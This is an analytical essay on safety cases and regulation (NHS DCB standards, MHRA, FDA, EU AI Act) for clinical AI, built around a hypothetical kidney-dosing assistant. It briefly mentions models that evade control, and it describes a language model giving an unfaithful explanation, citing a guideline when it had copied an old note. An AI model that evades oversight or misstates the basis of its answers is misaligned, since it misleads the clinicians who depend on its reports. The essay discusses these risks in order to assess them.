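AMLAS is a method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The requirements come from a separate safety analysis of the whole system. AMLAS explicitly assumes that this analysis assigned the right requirements to the component, which the wider safety case must justify. If the analysts never consider how old a kidney test result may be, a team could follow every later stage correctly and still build a dangerous assistant.

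The last stage of AMLAS covers the wider system. It requires developers to monitor whether their assumptions hold during use, plan for wrong inputs from other components and test the integrated system in realistic situations. Hawkins and colleagues also warn about delays in fetching data from other systems. The stages on data and training are harder to apply to a hosted language model, because AMLAS mainly addresses models that a team trains on labelled examples before release. A manufacturer that uses a hosted general-purpose model controls neither the examples nor the training.

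*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to the component that detects pedestrians in an emergency braking system. AMLAS requires 34 items of evidence and documentation.

Habli and colleagues describe software that learned from past cases how to dose vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in the dose can be dangerous. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of 2,160 cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who treated those patients. Guided by AMLAS, the researchers penalised large changes during training and gave the model information about the relative change in dose. The rate fell to 8%, which was still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. This is a good example of a clinical hazard leading to a specific change in a model, but the comparison does not show whether patients would have done better.

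Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) is a method that repeatedly derives safety requirements from an analysis of the system in its environment. The University of York published the current version of the guidance, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in July. According to Habli and colleagues, an argument made with SACE has to cover safety both within the intended operating conditions and outside them. For the kidney assistant, this would mean showing what happens when a doctor asks about a patient on dialysis, whom the context excludes.

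This broader view suits hospitals. According to the University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published*, a healthcare tool becomes part of a care pathway with many staff and options, and engineers have to assure the interactions between them. However, SACE is meant for systems that can make decisions without direct human control, so it fits an assistant that places orders better than one that advises a doctor. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapted SACE for trains, but the systems were still at the concept stage.

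The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument combines these methods in one structure. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits, who bears the risk and whether the trade-offs are fair. An argument about the whole system, based on SACE, supports it. The level below contains arguments about the models, with one kind, based on AMLAS, for models with a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models. Document retrieval used to improve a general-purpose model's answers can go in the part about its specific purpose.

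Safety arguments about general-purpose models have so far focused on catastrophic misuse and on models that evade control. They would be of little use for the kidney assistant, since proof that a model can't help build a weapon is not evidence that it reads a dosing table correctly. Habli and colleagues illustrate the BIG argument with separate examples, from a dressing robot to a satellite that detects wildfires. They do not present a complete safety case for one deployed system, from the ethical claims down to the model, and they call for case studies of actual AI systems.

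Aftab's thesis comes closest to clinical deployment. It presents a safety case for a voice agent, given the pseudonym "Hinata", that phones NHS patients after cataract surgery and asks about five warning symptoms. The argument covers four hazards: referring too few patients, referring too many, referring them late and confusing one patient with another. For missed referrals, it examines each step from recognising speech to choosing a reply. The wider controls include confirmation by the patient and review by a clinical supervisor.

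Two of the requirements show why such arguments need scrutiny. One is that Hinata detect remarks outside its scope with at least 90% accuracy, but the claim meant to satisfy it refers to correct identification with at least 90% *confidence*. A model can be confident and wrong, which is the problem Aftab's own experiments start from. The other requirement allows the language component to miss up to one in ten critical statements, so the case depends heavily on the later checks.

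Aftab interviewed one technical and two clinical stakeholders about the result. They found the hazards realistic and the safety case useful for governance and for thinking systematically about risk. Three people connected with the system or its clinical pathway are too few to validate the method, and the study did not measure whether the safety case reduced harm. Hinata does not use a large language model, and Aftab leaves such models to future work.

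*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework. It adds explanations of a model's behaviour to the safety documents that the NHS already requires, covering hazard identification, testing, clinical evaluation, release and monitoring. An explanation might rank the patient data that most influenced a conventional model's prediction, or trace the stated reasons for a language model's answer. The framework is a single author's proposal, illustrated with a simulated sepsis warning system.

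It also considers whether clinicians understand the explanations and whether the explanations change over time, but it focuses on the model's reasoning. In the original kidney example, a perfect explanation would be that the model chose the standard dose because the filtration rate was 92. A safety officer would find nothing wrong with this explanation unless she also checked where the 92 came from.

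These methods are not fully independent of each other. Ibrahim Habli of the University of York co-wrote AMLAS, SACE, the BIG argument and the critique by Feakins and colleagues, and he supervised Aftab's thesis. The shared view that safety is a property of the whole system is sensible, but it is held largely by one research community.

### Safety cases written to confirm a decision

A hospital that has already bought the assistant will want its safety case to succeed. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the established criticisms of such cases, and Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that rubber-stamp a decision. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found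 that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that AI developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. They describe good practice fairly, but they don't explain how to stop a hurried manufacturer from doing the opposite.

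Looking for counter-evidence is a more practical answer. The hospital could give a pharmacist a week and full access to the assistant, and ask her to write the strongest case that it is dangerous. Engineers have considered a formal version, the "risk case", as a replacement for the safety case, but Feakins and colleagues note that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence rejected it. Their rejection is a weaker objection to using the exercise as a supplement, since its purpose would be to find weaknesses in the safety case.

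Independent reviewers can help if they are allowed to see failed tests and abandoned claims as well as the finished document, and if they have enough authority to delay the launch. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, and the review criticised that company's work too.

### Rare harms and stated confidence

Suppose the hospital wants to show that an old kidney result leads to a displayed wrong dose in at most 1 in 10,000 questions. By the rule of three, testing this directly takes about 30,000 clean uses, or more than seven months of normal operation. The argument offers a shortcut by splitting the event in two:

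P(wrong dose) ≤ P(old result) × P(gate misses it | old result).

If 300 audited questions contain no old results, and the gate stops all 300 old results planted to test it, the upper bound is 1% for both the share of questions that contain an old result and the share of old results that the gate misses. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the share of questions in which an old result gets past the gate. The hospital can establish this with at least 90% confidence using only 600 checks.

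Planted old results, however, may not resemble real ones. If real ones occur mainly when the laboratory's connection hangs, and the gate uses the same connection, the gate could miss nearly all of them. The bound would then return to about 1 in 100, a hundred times the figure in the safety case. Numbers like this are useful if the safety case states the assumption beside them and includes a test of it, in this case one that interrupts the connection.

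Authors can also state how confident they are in each claim. SACE and Aftab's method attach separate confidence arguments to important steps, for example to explain why the list of hazards or symptoms is complete. Even high confidence in each part can leave considerable doubt about the whole. If each of the kidney assistant's seven sub-claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 30% if they are independent, and could be as high as 35% if they aren't. A hospital therefore shouldn't describe the whole case as 95% certain, although a false sub-claim won't necessarily lead to a patient being hurt, since other controls may still work.

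### Explanations as evidence

Explanations add another kind of uncertainty. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. A language model generates its explanation of a dose as text, just as it generated the dose, so the explanation may not be faithful. For example, the model might cite the hospital's guideline when it had copied the dose from an old note in the record.

Developers can test the explanation by changing the filtration rate from 92 to 28 and leaving the old note in place. If the dose stays the same, the explanation was probably false. Gigiu's framework includes such checks, and a safety case should rely on their results more than on the explanation. A plausible explanation can make errors harder to find, as it did for some errors in Ghafouri's study of automated judges.

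### Whether safety cases reduce harm

There appears to be no study showing that safety cases reduce harm to patients. Habli and colleagues, among the main advocates of safety cases, acknowledge the criticism that this regulatory approach lacks robust evidence of effectiveness. They write that, in practice, organisations adopt safety cases because the approach seems reasonable rather than because conclusive evidence supports it.

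It is hard to tell from other industries whether safety cases make systems safer. Oil companies and railways introduced them after major accidents, when they were also changing equipment, training and management, so a later fall in accidents could have many causes. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked infusion pump manufacturers to submit safety cases, but their effect is hard to isolate there too, because companies that write better safety cases may also build better pumps.

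A small experiment could at least test whether safety cases help people find faults. Researchers could give two groups of hospital reviewers the same kidney assistant and technical documents that somewhere describe the overnight database. One group would also get the test reports, and the other would get the same reports arranged in a safety case. The researchers would count how many reviewers in each group asked when the database was last updated.

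## Who must assure the integration layer

People are much more likely to ask how often a database updates if that is their job. Laws and standards assign the job, mostly by dividing the work between a product's manufacturer and the organisation that uses it. This division works badly for faults that arise between two products when each works as its maker intended.

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke. From 2009 to 2016, the record software of TPP, a supplier to English family doctors, gave some patients wrong scores because it matched clinical codes to the formula's inputs incorrectly, although the formula itself was correct. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, 2025) reports that the error affected between 260,000 and 270,000 people and that doctors had to review seven years' worth of patients again.

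### Two standards in England

England has separate safety standards for manufacturers of health software (DCB0129) and the organisations that deploy it (DCB0160). Both require a safety case and a hazard log, which lists the hazards with their causes and controls. Both also require a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who reviews the risks and signs off the software for use.

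A manufacturer can use one DCB0129 safety case for all its customers, but every hospital has to write its own under DCB0160. The manufacturer hands over its findings, and the hospital assesses what could go wrong locally. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, hospitals have the right to see the manufacturer's safety case report, which includes any controls that the manufacturer has transferred to them. For the original kidney assistant, the two hazard logs might have contained these invented entries:

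| | Manufacturer's log (DCB0129) | Hospital's log (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The screen presents a wrong dose as correct | The same |
| Cause | Retrieval returns an old kidney result | The IT department connected a database that updates overnight |
| Control | The product shows the date of each result | A live connection to the laboratory |
| Left for others | The hospital must supply current results | Doctors must report results that look old |

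Responsibility for finding the fault depends on who chose the database. If the manufacturer designed the assistant to read from it, the fault belongs in the manufacturer's log. If the manufacturer's instructions called for a live connection and the hospital used the overnight copy because it was easier, the hospital should have found the fault. If the instructions asked only for "laboratory results", each could argue that the other should have asked which data source to use.

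The record vendor also has a safety case, but the vendor may have built the overnight database for monthly statistics, where a day's delay is harmless. The developer of a general-purpose model usually has no duties under either standard, because it doesn't sell the model as health software.

In all these versions, the hospital is the last organisation with a duty to check the integration layer, and the only one that can run the fictitious-patient test in its own laboratory system. A hospital that builds its own assistant, as Saint-Luc and Stanford did, would also have to do the manufacturer's assurance work if it were in England.

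According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" these standards, which is less than a duty to comply. Oskrochi nevertheless calls the standards legal requirements, and NHS England itself calls them mandatory. Parliament has created stronger powers. A change that came into force in July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", and another in February 2026 made it possible to bind IT suppliers as well. NHS England expects to use these powers for future versions of the standards, but the old duty still applies to the current ones.

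### What hospitals have on file

No central body checks whether organisations follow the standards. Oskrochi and his co-authors therefore used freedom of information requests in February and March 2025 to ask each of 239 NHS organisations how many digital health technologies it used and how many of them had a safety case under each standard. The organisations were hospital and other provider trusts, ambulance trusts and integrated care boards, the regional bodies that plan local services.

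By June, 204 organisations had replied, and 178 of them gave a total. Together they reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Between 143 and 151 organisations, depending on the question, provided the figures behind these shares:

| Safety cases on file | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
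| Deployer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because their denominators differ. In the median organisation, 25.6% of the technologies had both safety cases. Thirteen organisations had both for every technology they used, and sixteen had no technology with both. The largest fully compliant trust had 50 technologies, so full compliance is possible even with a fairly long list.

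Oskrochi extrapolates that more than 10,000 deployments lack any documented assurance, assuming that the organisations that gave no compliance figures resemble those that did. A missing document is a poor measure of risk, and the study collected no data on how complex or hazardous each product was, so the estimate doesn't mean that all these deployments are dangerous. Some may have little to do with patient care, since the standards' original definition covers clerical and procurement software.

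The true position could be worse for other reasons. Some trusts reported only three technologies and one reported 1,115, which must partly reflect different ideas of what to count. One organisation thought that only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records) fell under the standards, and high compliance is easier to achieve with a short list. The researchers also counted safety cases without reading them, and they know of some that are just a lightly edited template or another organisation's document. A safety case copied from another hospital would be nearly useless for the overnight database, because that hospital may have had a live connection.

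Several of the researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Oskrochi sells clinical safety services to digital health companies. A co-author owns a consultancy that does the same and holds shares in Tortus AI, whose staff carried out the study of errors in drafted notes described earlier. But the figures came from the NHS organisations, which had no reason to make their compliance look worse than it was.

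A follow-up study, *Unfit for the future?*, examined why compliance was so low. According to an August 2026 BMJ Group press release, NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent clinical safety officers, which probably overstated the time available because most officers had other duties. Eleven organisations had made the role part of a senior leader's job. Oskrochi and his co-authors put the usual training at 9 to 12 hours.

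The average trust in the first study had 107 technologies. With 1.3 officers each working roughly 220 days a year, a trust of that size would have fewer than three working days a year for each technology, including new assessments, updates and incidents. An officer might find the overnight database in that time, but only if she knew enough about the hospital's data systems to look for it.

The follow-up study also lists poor understanding of the standards, immature governance and ineffective assurance processes as causes. One trust in the original survey said it didn't request the manufacturer's safety case when buying software, because suppliers should provide it by default. Another said it reviewed old systems after a serious incident or when they were being developed further. QRISK2 and the lost orders in Spokane are good reasons to doubt the second policy, because both faults harmed or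 misclassified patients long before anyone recognised their extent.

### The review of the standards

The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, before hospitals had large language models. NHS England held 11 focus groups on the two standards between January and July 2025. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory. They also said the standards omit areas including AI governance, complex interactions between systems and collaboration across organisations, and that the current means of ensuring compliance are insufficient.

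A public consultation followed and closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. Two of the consultation's 41 questions directly concern the kidney example. NHS England asked whether the standards should extend to integration with third-party systems, and whether they should cover accountability for risks that can move from one system to another. These questions suggest that the current text leaves both points unclear.

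NHS England told respondents that any changes to the mandatory specifications would probably come from the second section of the questionnaire. The questions on integration, transferable risks and AI are all in the third, optional section, which is mainly about guidance. A revision could therefore update the standards' definitions and documents but address the gap between products only in non-binding guidance. NHS England plans to publish a report on the responses with its proposed approach.

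### When a scribe counts as a medical device

NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes is more specific than the two standards and lists integration failures among the technical risks. In version 3, dated 29 July 2026, one of the first steps is to appoint a clinical safety officer and identify such risks. NHS England wants scribes to connect to the patient record, because disconnected notes and manual copying can put information in the wrong place. Hospitals should plan how clinicians will correct errors, and should collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Suppliers must meet all the requirements even during a pilot.

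The guidance relies heavily on the hospital to do this work. NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their evidence is complete. The hospital has to judge the quality of that evidence. It may also have to pay if a patient is harmed, since the guidance warns that liability can default to the trust when nobody can establish that another party is liable, or when the supplier has too little insurance. The trust could still sue the supplier.

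Much of the advice on integration concerns getting a finished note into the right record. Like the kidney assistant, a scribe that also reads from the record can fail when retrieving information. Rules in England treat these two products very differently.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples to show which products count as medical devices. Software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. A product that suggests diagnoses from a patient's test results is therefore a device, and so is one that orders tests by itself. A product that drafts a discharge letter for a clinician to review is not, even if it takes some of the information from the electronic record.

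The kidney assistant would very probably be a device because it recommends treatment. Suppose the hospital also has a letter-writing tool connected to the same overnight database. The tool could copy the filtration rate of 92 into a discharge letter, and the patient's family doctor could rely on that figure to prescribe the standard dose of another drug. The retrieval fault and the possible injury would be much the same, but no device rules would apply to the letter tool. The MHRA leaves the safe use of such products to NHS England's guidance. The two DCB standards still apply, but most of the technologies in Oskrochi's survey had no safety case under either.

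The manufacturer's marketing can also determine whether software counts as a device. The MHRA gives the example of two identical scribes that summarise a conversation, one of which is a device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A general disclaimer doesn't exempt a product if the manufacturer makes medical claims elsewhere, but the manufacturer can avoid the rules by making no such claims and keeping the product's functions administrative.

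### The four American criteria

In the United States, a hospital first has to establish whether the assistant is a device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes decision support software out of device regulation if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's results or a guideline.
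3. It gives a health professional recommendations on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

In its 2022 guidance on these criteria, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated software that gives a single specific answer as failing the third criterion, partly because users are more likely to accept an answer without thinking when it is the only one offered than when it is one of a list. Under the more lenient revision of 6 January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends only one option if that option is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other criteria.

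The kidney assistant would have a strong case for this treatment, because the guideline gives one dose for each range of filtration rates. The case is weaker when the patient is in septic shock, because the doctor may have no time to review the recommendation. On an ordinary ward, the doctor could compare the value of 92 with the guideline and find the recommendation consistent with it, even if the value was out of date. The fourth criterion is a sensible test of whether the software shows the basis for its recommendations, but it does little to establish that the data are current.

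If the assistant meets the criteria, the manufacturer does not have to show the FDA how its retrieval works. The hospital then has to rely on its contract and its own tests.

A separate federal programme certifies electronic health records. Developers of certified records must follow a user-centred design process for certain functions that affect safety, and must give users information about the predictive AI tools they supply, including how the developers trained and tested them. The office that runs the programme has proposed removing both requirements in a rule known as HTI-5, as part of a wider effort to cut the cost of regulation. They remain in force until a final rule removes them.

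Neither requirement would likely have revealed the overnight database. Information about a model's training doesn't cover its connection at a particular hospital, and usability tests normally use prepared data. User-centred design might have helped with the display, for instance by showing that doctors overlook the date of a result. Removing the user-centred design requirement would therefore leave hospitals with more to test themselves, but would shift only part of the kidney problem to them.

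### European duties and their dates

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption. If software has a medical purpose and provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it belongs at least in class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. Because a wrong dose can kill, the kidney assistant could be in one of the highest classes.

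The regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risks from negative interactions between their software and its IT environment, a requirement that closely fits the integration layer. A manufacturer that never considered where a hospital's kidney results come from would struggle to show that it had met this requirement. Manufacturers can't inspect every database in Europe, but they can specify how current the results must be and make the assistant reject any it can't verify.

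A European hospital that builds a device for its own patients is exempt from much of the regulation under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The device must still meet the safety requirements. If Saint-Luc's assistant counted as a device, its developers would have to consider the same interactions as a commercial manufacturer would.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI-based medical devices that need an independent assessment. The manufacturer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

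Another of the hospital's duties would help the kidney patient more than oversight. The hospital must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant to the system's purpose. An eleven-week-old kidney result is hard to call relevant to today's dose when a newer one exists. If the hospital had connected the overnight copy itself, it would therefore have had to find the fault, or at least would have had little excuse for missing it.

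The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. The manufacturer could learn from this documentation how the model tends to misread tables, but not how old a hospital's results are.

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. For medical devices and other products that already need an independent assessment, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For uses that the Act lists separately, such as the triage of emergency patients, they apply from 2 December 2027. The device rules already apply to the kidney assistant, but the AI Act won't require a hospital to check the relevance of the assistant's input data until August 2028.

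### Lighter rules and who does the work

Supporters of lighter rules point to the patients who wait while a useful tool goes through approval. NHS England and the MHRA argue in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that scribes can reduce paperwork and free time for more appointments, which would shorten waiting lists. They present the MHRA's guidance as clear and proportionate to risk. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, welcomed that clarity in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026). Cost matters most to small companies, and some members of NHS England's focus groups worried that innovative newcomers would find it particularly hard to meet safety standards.

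The kidney example also supports this side. A device certificate covers the manufacturer's product. The assessors would probably never have seen the hospital's database, so the patient might still have received the wrong dose from the assistant after a long and expensive delay to certify it.

The Royal College of Physicians, which also wants rapid adoption, disagrees about which products device rules should cover. It objects that scribes determine which information is important enough to include, and that a summary can influence treatment even if its manufacturer describes it as administrative. Suppliers previously had to register their product as a low-risk device to join NHS England's registry. The college's *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* says that without device rules, responsibility for omissions and errors will fall more heavily on individual clinicians and trusts. The college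 also expects that a serious failure could later lead to stricter rules than would have been necessary at the start. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a similar complaint from doctors and patient advocates, who say the MHRA relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

The case for lighter rules is convincing for a tool that only transcribes a conversation, because the doctor was there and can compare the text with what she remembers. It is much less convincing for a tool that retrieves data from the record. When the regulator steps back, the work of testing retrieval moves to hospitals. Hospitals in England have on average little more than one safety officer each, and no one outside the hospital routinely checks that officer's work. The hospital is formally responsible for the overnight database, but there is a good chance that nobody checks it.

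Hospitals also repeat one another's work. Oskrochi and his co-authors want a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' safety cases, a way for trusts to share their own assessments, and external accountability for compliance. The follow-up study suggests that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, enforce the standards. Sharing would help most if it included tests as well as documents. The manufacturer of the kidney assistant could write the test with the fictitious patient once, and every customer could run it on its own systems before launch.

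Contracts can fill some of the gaps sooner than legislation. In their letter, NHS England and the MHRA advise boards to secure the right to monitor performance and manage risks whenever the supplier updates the AI model. A hospital could similarly ask its record vendor to commit to announcing changes to databases and interfaces.
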